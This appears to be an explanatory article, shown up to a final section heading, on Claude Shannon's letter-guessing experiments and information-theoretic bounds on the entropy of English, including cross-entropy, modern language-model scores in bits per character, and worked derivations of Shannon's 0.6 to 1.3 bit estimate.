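# Shannon's guessing method for the entropy of English, and what predicting a sequence shows about the learner

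## Entropy and the cost of coding English one letter at a time

Shannon's guessing method measures how predictable written English is. A person reads part of a passage and guesses the next letter until they get it right, then moves on to the following letter. The number of guesses shows how much the earlier text narrowed down the next letter. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the American mathematician Claude Shannon converted these counts into bits, the binary digits in which engineers measure message length. A code that handles every letter of English separately needs just over four bits per letter. Shannon estimated that about one bit per letter is enough when the preceding hundred letters are known.

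The difference between those two numbers raises questions about how predictable English is, how much of its predictability comes from far back in the text, and what a predictor must know. Someone who guesses letters well must know spelling and grammar, and perhaps a good deal about the subject of the passage. Language models, which are computer programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text, now do nearly the same task on a vast scale. Answering these questions requires an exact measure of information, which Shannon had worked out three years before the guessing experiments.

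### Surprisal, entropy and redundancy

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) set aside the meaning of messages. For the engineer, a message is one selection from a set of possible messages, and the equipment must be able to handle any of them. Likely messages should get shorter codes than unlikely ones. Telegraphers already did this with Morse code, which uses a single dot for E and much longer signals for Q, X and Z.

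The surprisal of a symbol with probability p is −log₂ p bits. A symbol with even odds has a surprisal of 1 bit, a one-in-four symbol 2 bits, a one-in-eight symbol 3 bits. Because of the logarithm, surprisals add where probabilities multiply, so a message of several independent symbols costs the sum of its parts. Entropy is the average surprisal of a source:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Shannon's example is a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D independently, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and their weighted average, the entropy, is 1.75 bits per letter. Four equally likely letters would have an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits per letter, the maximum for any four-letter source. Redundancy is the fraction by which the entropy falls short of that maximum, here 1 − 1.75/2, or 12.5 per cent.

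A simple code achieves this saving by writing A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can split the stream of digits into letters without separators. The average length is 1.75 digits per letter, which equals the entropy.

### What the source coding theorem guarantees

The match is exact only because every probability in the example is a power of one half. With other probabilities, a code for single symbols wastes part of a bit each time, so Shannon coded long blocks instead. He listed all possible messages of N symbols from the most to the least probable and gave each message of probability p a codeword of length log₂(1/p), rounded up to a whole number. The codeword's digits are the total probability of all the messages ahead of it in the list, written as a binary fraction to that many places. In the four-letter example, the totals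 are 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8, which are .0, .10, .110 and .111 in binary, and the digits after the point give the code above.

Rounding up adds less than one bit to each block of N symbols, or less than 1/N of a bit per symbol. As the blocks lengthen, the average number of bits per symbol approaches the entropy of the source. By the source coding theorem, no code that lets the receiver recover the message exactly can average fewer bits per symbol than the entropy. Entropy is therefore the average number of bits per symbol that the best possible code needs. The list of codewords for long messages would be too long to write out, so practical compressors predict one symbol at a time and use those predictions to encode the message.

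Shannon also related entropy to the number of strings a source is likely to produce. If the entropy is H bits per symbol, about 2ᴺᴴ of the possible strings of N symbols share nearly all of the probability. If English carries one bit per letter, roughly 2¹⁰⁰ passages of a hundred letters are plausible, out of about 2⁴⁷⁵ possible strings of letters and spaces.

### How context lowers the cost

Letters in English depend on one another. Another of Shannon's artificial sources, which uses only three letters, shows how this dependence affects the calculations. After an A, the next letter is B 80 per cent of the time and C 20 per cent. After a B, it is A or B with equal probability. After a C, it is A 50 per cent of the time, B 40 per cent and C 10 per cent. In a long run, A makes up 9/27 of the text, B 16/27 and C 2/27.

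An observer who knows only those overall frequencies faces an entropy of 1.25 bits per letter. An observer who also sees the previous letter faces 0.72 bits after an A, 1 bit after a B and 1.36 bits after a C. Weighted by how often each letter occurs, these average 0.93 bits, which is the conditional entropy of the next letter given the one before. Seeing a C leaves the observer more uncertain than knowing only the overall frequencies. Particular contexts can increase uncertainty in this way, but context never increases it on average.

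The N-gram entropy, F_N, extends the idea to longer contexts. It is the average uncertainty about a letter for someone who knows the N−1 letters before it:

F_N = −Σ p(b, j) log₂ p(j | b)

Here b runs over all blocks of N−1 letters and j over the letters that can follow. F_N also equals the entropy of blocks of N letters minus the entropy of blocks of N−1 letters, which is how people usually compute it from tables. F₁ uses the frequencies of single letters, F₂ those of pairs, and F₃ those of triples. Shannon proved that F_N never rises as N grows and that it approaches a limit, the entropy rate of the source. In the three-letter example, F₂ and all later values are 0.93, because the probabilities for each letter depend only on the letter before it.

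The proof assumes that every long sequence from the source has the same statistics, a property called ergodicity. English fits this assumption only loosely, because legal contracts and sonnets have different statistics however long they are. "The entropy of English" therefore always means the entropy of a particular body of English. Shannon warned that figures for structure on the scale of paragraphs and chapters become erratic and depend more on the type of text.

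### Shannon's figures for letters, pairs and triples

Shannon calculated the first terms from printed tables of letter frequencies, many of them made for codebreakers. He used two alphabets, one of 26 letters and one that also counted the space between words as a 27th letter.

| Statistics used | 26 letters (bits per letter) | 27 symbols (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|---|
| None: all symbols equally likely (F₀) | 4.70 | 4.76 |
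| Single-letter frequencies (F₁) | 4.14 | 4.03 |
| Pairs (F₂) | 3.56 | 3.32 |
| Triples (F₃) | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Word frequencies | 2.62 | 2.14 |

The first row is log₂ 26 and log₂ 27. The second row is the average number of bits per letter when each letter is coded independently, the "over four bits" mentioned in the opening. For the 27-symbol alphabet, this is only about 15 per cent lower than the first row. The entropy calculated from the tables for pairs is 7.70 bits per pair. Subtracting 4.14 bits for the first letter leaves 3.56 bits for the second letter once the first is known. For triples, the same method gives 11.0 − 7.7 = 3.3 bits for the third letter once the first two are known.

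Shannon trusted his figure for triples less than his other figures. The table he used left out triples that straddle two words, such as WOW and OWO in TWO WORDS, so he estimated their frequencies by assuming that the end of one word and the start of the next are independent. The sample was also small for so many combinations.

The 27-symbol column starts higher because it has one more symbol, then drops below the 26-letter column. The space is the most common symbol in English text, at about 18 per cent, but it adds length and hardly any information, because a reader who can see whole words can nearly always tell where it falls. An average word has 4.5 letters, or 5.5 symbols with its space, so for longer contexts Shannon multiplied the 26-letter figure by 4.5/5.5, or 0.818, which turns 2.62 into 2.14.

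### The word figure and Zipf's law

No frequency tables existed for strings of four or more letters, so Shannon used word frequencies instead. The linguist George Zipf had pointed out that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. In English, "the" accounts for 7.1 per cent of running text and "of" for 3.4 per cent, and the nth most common word has a probability of about 0.1/n. The rule cannot hold for every rank, because the sum of 0.1/n grows without limit. Shannon cut the list off where the probabilities add up to one, which he placed at rank 8,727, and calculated an entropy of 11.82 bits per word. Dividing by an average word length of 4.5 letters gives 2.62 bits per letter.

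Shannon made an arithmetic error in his word estimate. *Zipf's law and entropy* (Yavuz, 1974) moved the cut-off to 12,366 words and lowered the entropy to 9.27 bits per word. The new cut-off is right, but the sum comes to 9.72 bits, so the printed figure probably has two digits swapped. At 9.72 bits per word, Zipf's rule implies 2.16 bits per letter. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018) reports 10.85 bits per word for a corpus of a billion English words, or about 2.4 bits per letter at Shannon's word length, which falls between his original figure and the corrected one. *The Entropy of Words* gives a lower average than either, about nine bits per word, across more than a thousand languages. The word-based estimates for English differ by almost half a bit per letter, but all are well below the figure for triples.

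Shannon explained that the entropy per letter calculated from whole words is lower than F_N would be at N = 4.5, the length of an average word. F₄ and F₅ are calculated from groups of four or five letters wherever they fall, including groups that run across a word boundary, and letters constrain each other much more tightly inside a word than across a boundary. The calculation from whole words uses only the letter groups inside words. Shannon thought its result was nearer to F₅ or F₆.

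### What short-range counts capture

Shannon illustrated each row of the table by generating text that follows only that row's statistics. To imitate pairs, he opened a book at random, picked a letter, opened the book elsewhere, read on until that letter appeared, wrote down the letter after it, and repeated this with the new letter. With triples, the output begins "IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT FROURE". Most of it is pronounceable, and some of it is English. When he chose whole words, each based on the word before it, he got "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". Shannon remarked that the samples stay coherent over about twice the range of context used to generate them.

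Counts therefore show that spelling and common word order constrain English heavily. By 1948 Shannon had put the entropy at roughly 2.3 bits per letter and the redundancy at about 50 per cent, considering only patterns that span up to about eight letters. He said that several independent methods agreed on the 50 per cent. One was to calculate it from the artificial texts. Another was to delete letters from a passage and ask someone to restore them. If the person can restore the text when half its letters are missing, more than half of it was redundant. He also related the figure to crosswords. Any grid of letters would be a valid puzzle in a language without redundancy, but large puzzles would be impossible if the language were very redundant. On rough assumptions, large crosswords are just possible when redundancy is about 50 per cent.

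Counts of this kind don't capture the influence of the rest of the sentence or page, such as a distant subject that a verb must agree with, a name introduced two paragraphs earlier, or the topic. The obvious remedy is to count longer blocks.

### Why counting cannot go much further

There are 27^N possible blocks of N symbols. That gives 19,683 blocks of three, about 14 million blocks of five, 206 trillion blocks of ten, and a 144-digit number of blocks of a hundred. English uses only a tiny fraction of them, but that fraction is still far too large for any library to contain. Most long blocks that occur in a text occur only once.

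This makes the estimates of F_N too low as well as noisy. If a block appears only once in the sample, only one letter follows it there, so a tally gives that letter a probability of 1. The error grows with N until the estimated entropy is zero.

*A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (Guerrero, 2009) shows how entropy estimates from block counts fail as the blocks get longer. Guerrero counted blocks of up to 500 characters in 21 novels, totalling 20.3 million characters, keeping capitals and punctuation and treating each book separately. For *Don Quixote*, the longest at 2.16 million characters, the estimates of F₁ to F₅ are 4.39, 3.46, 2.75, 2.12 and 1.62 bits. They fall to 0.03 bits at N = 11 and then turn negative, which a true conditional entropy cannot do. For *Heart of Darkness*, a tenth of the length, they turn negative at N = 9.

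The cause is the length of the books. Guerrero cut each one into blocks that do not overlap, and a book of L characters holds only L/N of these. Even if all the blocks differ, their measured entropy cannot exceed log₂(L/N), a ceiling that falls as N rises. For *Don Quixote* at N = 15, the ceiling is 17.13 bits and the measured value is 17.09, so the measurement reflects the size of the book and almost nothing about English. The error also appears at small N. The two books have similar values of F₃, 2.75 and 2.73 bits, but F₅ is 1.62 for the long one and 1.10 for the short one. Differences of style may account for part of that gap, though the shorter books in the set generally have lower values of F₅. Guerrero's overall estimate of 1.58 bits per character comes from the point where each curve crosses zero, which shifts with the length of the book, so the estimate deserves little weight.

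Recent estimates can still suffer from having too little text for the length of the blocks. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (Scharringhausen, 2026) compared American English with text written by language models, using contexts of up to six characters and samples that mostly ran to millions of words. As the paper points out, an alphabet of about 45 characters allows some four million possible blocks of four. Two of its extrapolated entropies came out below zero, though entropy cannot be negative.

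Better statistical methods help only a little. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* finds that when each symbol depends only on the one before, the text needed for a reliable estimate grows as S²/log S, where S is the number of symbols. Doubling the vocabulary nearly quadruples the text required, even with a context of a single word.

### Cross-entropy, or how to score any predictor

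The way out is to stop tabulating contexts and to score a predictor. Take anything that assigns probabilities to the next symbol, by whatever means, and let it meet real text. Each time, charge it the surprisal of the symbol that occurred, under the probability it had given. The average charge is its cross-entropy. If the true probabilities are p and the predictor's are q, then in expectation

cross-entropy = −Σ p log₂ q = −Σ p log₂ p + Σ p log₂(p/q)

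The first term on the right is the true entropy. The second is the penalty for wrong probabilities, called relative entropy or Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative. The natural logarithm of any positive number x is at most x − 1, so Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p, which is at most zero because probabilities add up to one. Reversing the sign shows that the penalty is at least zero. It is exactly zero only when q equals p throughout.

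The earlier source, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 for A, B, C and D, has an entropy of 1.75 bits per letter. With no information about these probabilities, a predictor that gives each letter 1/4 uses an average of 2 bits per letter, a penalty of 0.25 bits. A predictor that swaps the probabilities of A and D uses 2.5 bits, more than the predictor that treats all four letters as equally likely. If a predictor gives zero probability to a letter that then occurs, encoding that letter would take infinitely many bits.

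In running text, the same sum applies to each context. A predictor that sees the previous N−1 letters needs at least F_N bits per letter on average, and F_N is at least the entropy rate. Every predictor therefore gives an upper bound on the entropy of the text, and a better predictor gives a tighter one. The bound doesn't depend on knowing the true probabilities, but the predictor must fix its probabilities for each symbol before seeing it. Tallies such as Guerrero's break that condition because they take their probabilities from the same text they score, so their result can fall below the true entropy. The bound also holds only on average, since a short passage may happen to be easy to predict.

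Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, use language models in this way and distinguish two quantities that are easy to confuse. The first is the model's average surprisal on real text, which is an upper bound on the entropy of English. The second is the entropy of the model's own probabilities, which measures its uncertainty before the next symbol appears. This second quantity does not bound the entropy of English, because an overconfident model has low uncertainty even when its predictions are poor. The two quantities agreed closely at long contexts in three of the four models they tested, but in the fourth, Qwen3 8B, the model's own uncertainty was systematically too low.

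### Nats, tokens, characters and bytes

Published scores for language models are hard to compare with Shannon's because they use different units. A language model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its developers usually report its cross-entropy in nats per token. A nat is the unit used when logarithms are natural instead of base 2. This cross-entropy is also called log-perplexity, and its exponential is the perplexity.

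Getting from there to bits per character takes two divisions:

bits per character = (nats per token ÷ ln 2) ÷ (characters per token)

Suppose a model scores 2.5 nats per token on ordinary web text. Its perplexity is e^2.5, or about 12, so its average uncertainty is that of a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. Dividing 2.5 by ln 2 (0.693) converts the score to 3.61 bits per token. Scheibner and colleagues found that the tokens of one small open model, OLMo 2 1B, average 4.79 characters on a large collection of web pages. At that length, 3.61 bits per token is 0.75 bits per character. The same model's tokens average only 3.93 characters on a collection of poetry, where a score of 2.5 nats per token would be 0.92 bits per character. Scores per token are therefore not comparable between texts, or between models that divide text differently.

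Bits per byte is the same measure as bits per character, but counted over bytes, the eight-bit units in which computers store text. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion from nats per token: multiply by the number of tokens, then divide by the number of bytes and by ln 2. In the usual UTF-8 encoding, an unaccented English letter takes one byte, while curly quotation marks and accented letters take two or three. If the web text above averaged 1.01 bytes per character, 0.753 bits per character would become 0.746 bits per byte.

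Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that bits per byte depends on how text is divided into tokens, although many researchers regard it as neutral. They tested untrained models, which give roughly equal odds to every token in the vocabulary. Such a model needs about log₂ V bits per token for a vocabulary of V tokens. A larger vocabulary raises the number of bits per token but needs fewer tokens to cover the text, and on English web pages the total number of bits is lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Two released vocabularies of 200,000 tokens, one of which allows tokens to run across word boundaries, differed by 0.88 bits per byte before any training.

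The head start arises because software builds these vocabularies by merging strings of characters that often occur together. The list of tokens therefore already contains much of the short-range structure that Shannon took from his frequency tables. On the answers to one multiple-choice exam, an untrained model with about 39,000 tokens needed roughly 135 bits for 44.3 bytes, or about 3 bits per byte, which is close to Shannon's figure for letter triples. The total still gives a bound on entropy, since it is the length of a working code for the text. But a low score is partly due to the vocabulary, and comparing two models with different tokenizers doesn't show how much.

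## Shannon's guessing experiments of 1951

Tables of letter groups stop at three or four letters, but people who read English routinely predict it over much longer stretches. Shannon started from this fact and argued that anyone who speaks a language has an enormous implicit knowledge of its statistics. People use this knowledge when they fill in a missing letter while proofreading or finish someone else's phrase. Few speakers could give the probability that R follows THE, but most can name the letter that seems most likely there and, if that one is wrong, the letter to try next. A person's guesses can therefore be used in place of tables for longer groups, which nobody could compile.

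### One guess per letter

For the first experiment, Shannon chose a short passage that the subject had not read and wrote it in 27 symbols, the 26 capital letters and the space. The subject guessed the first letter. Shannon either confirmed the guess or gave the correct letter, and they moved on to the next one. The subject wrote down the correct text as it grew and used it for later guesses.

Shannon recorded each correct guess as a dash and each miss as the letter the subject should have named. Part of the record reads:

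```
READING LAMP ON THE DESK SHED GLOW ON
REA----------O------D----SHED-GLO--O-
```

The subject missed R, E and A, then guessed the next ten symbols correctly, including all of LAMP and the spaces on both sides of it. In DESK, the subject missed the D but guessed the E, S and K correctly. The subject then missed all four letters of SHED.

Over the whole passage, the subject guessed 89 of 129 symbols correctly, or 69 per cent. The errors came mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where, as Shannon put it, the line of thought has more possibility of branching out. In the first 81 symbols, the subject missed the first letter of 11 of the 17 words, but only 15 of the other 64 symbols. None of these errors came later than the fourth letter of a word, and the subject predicted all 17 spaces, which fits the earlier calculation that the space carries hardly any information.

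### Guessing until the letter is right

A single guess per letter wastes evidence, because a letter that the subject would have named second looks the same in the record as one that would have come twentieth. In the next experiment, the subject kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon wrote down the number of guesses. The passage begins like this, with a low line for each space:

```
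T H E R E _ I S _ N O _ R  E V  E R S E _ O N _ A _ M O T O R C Y C L E
1 1 1 5 1 1 2 1 1 2 1 1 15 1 17 1 1 1 2 1 3 2 1 2 2 7 1 1 1 1 4 1 1 1 1
```

REVERSE was the hardest word in this stretch. The subject needed 15 guesses for its R and 17 for its V, because many more common words could follow THERE IS NO. After REV, the subject got each of the next three letters on the first guess. In MOTORCYCLE, the subject needed seven guesses for the M and four for the first C, but only one for each of the other eight letters.

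The full passage has 102 symbols. The subject needed one guess for 79 of them, two guesses for 8, three for 3, four for 2 and five for 2. The remaining 8 took more than five. Shannon called results like these typical of a good subject with ordinary literary English. He said that newspaper writing, scientific work and poetry generally led to somewhat poorer scores, but gave no figures for them.

### The reduced text and the identical twin

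Shannon called the line of numbers the reduced text. It holds exactly the same information as the sentence above it, though it appears to hold much less because more than three quarters of its entries are the number 1. To show that the two are equivalent, Shannon imagined that the guesser has a twin who is "mathematically, not just biologically identical", so that both respond the same way to the same problem.

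Suppose the second twin receives only the numbers. Given the same preceding text, the twins would guess letters in the same order. The first number is 1, so the first letter is the second twin's first guess, T. The next two numbers are also 1, which gives H and E. The fourth number is 5, so the fourth letter is the twin's fifth guess, R. Each recovered letter is added to the known text, so the second twin always has the same context as the first twin did and can recover the whole passage.

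The dashes in the first experiment work the same way. The twin learns from a dash that the guess was right, and reads the correct letter from the record wherever the guess was wrong.

The argument holds even when the guesses are poor. A poor guesser's reduced text contains more high numbers, but a twin can still recover the original from it. The twins must, however, rank the letters identically at every point. If their rankings differed even once, the second twin might write down a wrong letter, and every later guess would then be based on a corrupted text.

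Shannon turned the twins into a design for a communication system. A predictor at the sending end ranks the possible next letters, and the sender transmits the rank of the actual letter. An identical predictor at the receiving end produces the same ranking, so the receiver can use the number to find the letter. Only the sequence of numbers, called the reduced text, is transmitted. Both predictors incorporate knowledge of English, so the numbers are enough to recover the text, but only for a receiver with the same predictor.

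Human twins of this kind do not exist, but Shannon described how to do without them. He reasoned that good prediction rarely needs more than some fairly small number N of preceding letters, and there are only finitely many strings of N letters. An experimenter could ask the subject to rank the possible next letters after every such string, then use the complete list at both ends of the line. Even for strings of ten letters, the list would be as impractical to compile as the frequency tables it replaces, but it shows that the argument depends on nothing about the human mind except a fixed rule for guessing. A computer program supplies such a rule easily, because two copies of it give the same guesses. Since no two people think exactly alike, Moradi, Grzymala-Busse and Roberts (1998), in *Entropy of English text*, proposed building Shannon's system from a learning program.

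Recoding the text in this way makes its redundancy easier to measure. In ordinary English, the redundancy lies in constraints among groups of letters, such as the spelling of words or the agreement of a verb with its subject. Much of it shows up in the reduced text as differences in the frequencies of single symbols. The new alphabet runs from 1 to 27, with 1 extremely common and symbols above 20 hardly ever occurring. An experimenter can estimate these 27 frequencies from a modest sample and, because the recoding loses no information, use them to help estimate the entropy of the original text.

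### How the score changes with the number of known letters

The two short passages mix easy letters near the end with hard ones near the start, so they don't show how much each additional letter of context helps. To measure this, Shannon picked 100 samples of 15 letters at random from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. The subject guessed at each letter in turn until getting it right. This gave 100 results with no preceding letters, 100 with one, and so on up to 14. In a further test, the subject had 100 letters of each passage and, according to Moradi and colleagues, guessed only the letter that followed.

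The subject could consult tables of the frequencies of single letters, pairs and triples, a table of the letters that begin words, a list of common words with their frequencies, and a dictionary. The scores therefore measure how well a person could predict text with these aids. The subject could look up short-range statistics but had to rely on their own sense of the language for longer patterns.

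Part of Shannon's main table follows, with his results for the fifth and later guesses added together:

| Guess that was right | 0 letters known | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18.2 | 29.2 | 36 | 47 | 58 | 67 | 60 | 80 |
| Second | 10.7 | 14.8 | 20 | 18 | 19 | 10 | 18 | 7 |
| Third | 8.6 | 10.0 | 12 | 14 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Fourth | 6.7 | 8.6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
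| Fifth or later | 55.8 | 37.4 | 25 | 18 | 17 | 15 | 12 | 10 |

For example, the 19 in the second row means that when the subject knew five letters, the second guess was right in 19 of 100 samples.

The first two columns contain decimals because Shannon calculated them from frequency tables, as the scores of someone who used the tables perfectly, instead of measuring them in the experiment. With no letters known, the best first guess is the space, which is right 18.2 per cent of the time, and the best second guess is E, at 10.7 per cent. With one letter known, the table of letter pairs gives the best order of guesses. These figures are more stable than the rest because they are based on long samples of English, but unlike the other columns, they describe ideal guessing rather than a person's actual guesses.

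Correct first guesses rise from 18 per cent with no context to 58 per cent with five known letters. They then fluctuate, at 48, 66, 66, 67, 62, 58, 66, 72 and 60 per cent for six to fourteen known letters. Yet Shannon proved that an ideal predictor's chance of being right within any given number of guesses never falls as the context grows. The dips therefore come from the small sample, and perhaps from lapses by the subject. When the true rate is about 65 per cent, chance alone typically moves a count out of 100 by about five in either direction.

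With 100 letters known, the subject guessed the next letter on the first try 80 times out of 100, and never needed more than 14 guesses. With seven to fourteen letters known, the average was about 65 correct first guesses out of 100, and a gap of 15 is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. So for this subject and this book, text more than 14 letters back helped with the guessing.

### Guessing backwards

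Shannon also had the subject work from right to left, guessing the letter before the ones already known. The subject found this much harder but did nearly as well. Shannon compared two samples of 101 letters from the same source, one guessed in each direction. The subject's first guess was right 70 times going forwards and 66 times going backwards. The difference was larger among the hardest letters, where 9 took more than eight guesses going backwards and 4 did going forwards. Samples this small can easily differ this much by chance.

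In theory, predicting a text backward is as hard as predicting it forward. Reversing a text reverses every block in it but leaves each block's frequency unchanged, so the block entropies that determine F_N, and therefore F_N itself, stay the same.

The equality holds for the average over all contexts, but forward and backward uncertainty can differ greatly in any one context. The letter after a Q is almost certainly U, but many letters can come before a U. In the three-letter source from the previous section, an observer predicting backwards has 0.50 bits of uncertainty about the letter before an A, 1.23 bits before a B and 0.47 bits before a C. All three differ from the forward figures, and C changes from the hardest context to the easiest, but the weighted average is again 0.93 bits.

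The theorem applies to an ideal predictor and does not guarantee that people can guess well in reverse. Readers practise in only one direction, and a subject might have known how English words continue without being able to say how they begin. The nearly equal scores suggest that this subject could use most of their knowledge in both directions, though a single pair of samples is weak evidence.

### Who guessed, and what they guessed

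Shannon called the person guessing simply "the subject" and thanked Mary E. Shannon and the engineer B. M. Oliver for help with the experimental work. Moradi and colleagues state that his wife was the only subject. Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, also attributes the 100 trials with long contexts to one person.

Scientific American's *Betty Shannon, Unsung Mathematical Genius* describes Mary Elizabeth Shannon, known as Betty, as a gifted mathematician who had worked at Bell Labs as a "computer", one of the women who carried out calculations for the engineers. She edited her husband's papers and wrote a technical memorandum on composing music by a stochastic process, which draws notes at random according to set probabilities. If she was the guesser, the subject understood the statistics of sequences far better than an ordinary reader would.

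A skilled subject helps in measuring the entropy of English, because a better predictor comes closer to the true value. The choice of subject matters more when judging how well people in general predict text. Robert Fano had a class of graduate students repeat the test and reported in *Processing and Transmission of Information* that their entropy estimates were somewhat higher than Shannon's. Moradi and colleagues found large differences between guessers.

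Using a single book limits the results in two ways. First, Malone's biography represents one kind of prose, and Shannon reported that other kinds gave poorer scores. Second, the subject could learn the book during the test. The hundred passages of 100 letters contain 10,000 letters about Jefferson and Virginia, and someone who has read most of them can guess names and topics that the current passage has not yet mentioned. The column for 100 known letters may therefore include some help from earlier passages, which would make English look slightly more predictable from 100 letters than it is.

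The 27-symbol alphabet also changes the task. In the motorcycle passage, a new sentence begins after MOTORCYCLE without a full stop or capital letter. The A that opens it took three guesses, and the F and R of FRIEND took eight and six. Punctuation would have shown the subject that a sentence had ended, but the subject would also have had to guess the punctuation. Scores for Shannon's stripped text therefore don't carry over directly to ordinary printed English.

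The guess numbers also don't show how confident the subject was. The subject guessed both the T that opens the motorcycle passage and the E that ends MOTORCYCLE on the first try. The T had no context before it, and hundreds of sentences were possible, whereas hardly any letter but E could have followed MOTORCYCL. The surprisals of the two letters must have been very different, yet both appear as 1 in the reduced text. Guess counts can therefore give only a range for the entropy, not a single value.

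## How counts of guesses bound the entropy

A record of guesses confines the entropy of a text to a range. Let q₁ be the share of letters that the guesser gets on the first guess, q₂ the share on the second, and so on up to q₂₇, so that all the shares add up to one. If the guesser knows the N−1 letters before each one, then, as Shannon proved,

Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ F_N ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

where i runs from 1 to 27 and q₂₈ counts as zero. The right-hand side is the entropy of the guess numbers for someone who knows only how often each number occurs. It is an upper bound on F_N for any guesser with a fixed ranking of the letters in each context. The left-hand side is a lower bound only for an ideal predictor, who always tries letters in order of their true probability.

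Shannon gives the example of a guesser who gets 60 per cent of letters on the first guess, 20 per cent on the second, 5 per cent each on the third and fourth, and 2.5 per cent each on the fifth to the eighth. With these percentages, the formulas give a lower bound of 1.10 bits per letter and an upper bound of 1.87.

### Why the entropy cannot be higher

In a given context, such as a T followed by an H, the guesser's ranking assigns a different number to each possible next letter. E might be 1 and A might be 2. Anyone who knows the context and the ranking is therefore exactly as uncertain about the next number as about the next letter. This is true in every context, so the average uncertainty about the next number, for someone who knows the context, is F_N.

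An observer who knows the overall shares but not the context has an uncertainty of −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ about the next number. Context never increases uncertainty on average, so F_N, the uncertainty of an observer who has the context, cannot exceed this value.

Scoring the guesser as a predictor leads to the same upper bound. Suppose a program copies the guesser's rankings and, in every context, gives probability q₁ to the letter ranked first, q₂ to the letter ranked second, and so on. Its average surprisal is −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ, and no predictor with the same context can average less than F_N. The bound is higher than F_N because the program gives the letter ranked first the same probability after MOTORCYCL as at the start of a sentence.

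In Shannon's illustration, the letters found on the first guess contribute 0.60 × 0.74 = 0.44 bits, and those found on the second contribute 0.20 × 2.32 = 0.46 bits. The third and fourth guesses add 0.22 bits each, and the last four add 0.13 bits each, for a total of 1.87 bits.

### Why an ideal predictor's entropy cannot be lower

For the lower bound, Shannon pictured the shares as a row of bars, tallest on the left, and cut them into horizontal slabs. In the illustration, the bottom slab spans all eight bars and is 0.025 high. The next slab spans the first four bars, the third spans the first two, and the top slab is the part of the first bar that rises above the second.

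| Width of slab | Height | Probability in slab | Entropy within slab (bits) | Contribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.025 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 1.10 bits. In general, a slab i bars wide has height qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁ and total probability i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁). All i outcomes in it are equally likely, so its entropy is log₂ i. The sum of probability times entropy over all slabs is the left-hand side of Shannon's inequality.

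The proof that F_N cannot be below this sum starts with one context. An ideal predictor ranks letters by probability, so the bars for that context descend and divide into slabs. Suppose the source chooses the next letter in two stages. It picks a slab at random, in proportion to the probability the slab contains, and then picks one of that slab's letters with equal chances. Each letter keeps its original probability. An observer who knew the slab would have log₂ i bits of uncertainty left. Extra information cannot raise uncertainty on average, so an observer who doesn't know the slab has an uncertainty of at least the average of log₂ i over the slabs. Shannon stated this step as a general rule that adding distributions together never lowers the entropy.

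Each context has its own slabs, and the last step is to combine them. Slabs of the same width have the same entropy, so only their total probability matters. Adding up the slabs of each width across contexts, weighted by how often each context occurs, gives exactly the slabs of the overall shares, because each overall share is the average of the shares in the separate contexts. The average uncertainty across contexts, F_N, is therefore at least the sum in the table.

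The first step of the proof relies on the ideal ranking. If a guesser tries a less likely letter before a more likely one, the bars for that context rise somewhere, and a row of bars that rises cannot be divided into slabs of this kind.

### From the hundred-letter column to 0.6 and 1.3 bits

When Shannon's subject knew 100 letters, the numbers of successes on guesses 1 to 14 were 80, 7, 0, 3, 4, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The formulas give 0.65 and 1.24 bits if these counts are used unadjusted. An ideal predictor's share of successes never rises from one guess to the next, but these counts rise several times, as is bound to happen with only 100 trials. The fourth guess succeeded three times and the third never did, so the third term of the lower formula is negative and takes 0.14 bits off the lower figure.

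Shannon therefore smoothed the counts before he used them. In his one worked example, the column for three known letters, he kept the first three counts (47, 18 and 14) and spread the remaining 21 successes evenly over guesses 4 to 20. This gives bounds of 1.75 and 2.69 bits. Shannon printed 1.7 and 2.6, so he seems to have dropped the last digit instead of rounding.

He did not say how he grouped the hundred-letter column, but a similar grouping reproduces his result. Guesses 3 to 7 succeeded ten times in all, or 2 per cent each when shared evenly. Guesses 8 to 14 succeeded three times, or 0.43 per cent each. The upper bound is then

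0.80 × 0.32 + 0.07 × 3.84 + 0.10 × 5.64 + 0.03 × 7.87 = 1.33 bits.

For the lower bound, the slabs are 1, 2, 7 and 14 bars wide and contain probabilities of 0.73, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.06. Their entropies are 0, 1, 2.81 and 3.81 bits, so the sum is

0.10 × 1 + 0.11 × 2.81 + 0.06 × 3.81 = 0.64 bits.

These are Shannon's published bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

Mahoney smoothed the same column differently, replacing each count with the average of the counts for guesses between half and twice its number. The bounds became 0.68 and 1.43 bits. The upper bound rose more because this method gives small probabilities to guesses 15 to 27, which the subject never needed in 100 trials. Mahoney called the method somewhat crude. Its probabilities add up to slightly more than one, though rescaling them changes the bounds by only about 0.01 bits. Some allowance for very late guesses is reasonable, since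 a longer test would probably have produced a few, but its size is a matter of judgement and here changes the upper bound by a tenth of a bit.

### What "one bit" and "75 per cent" stand for

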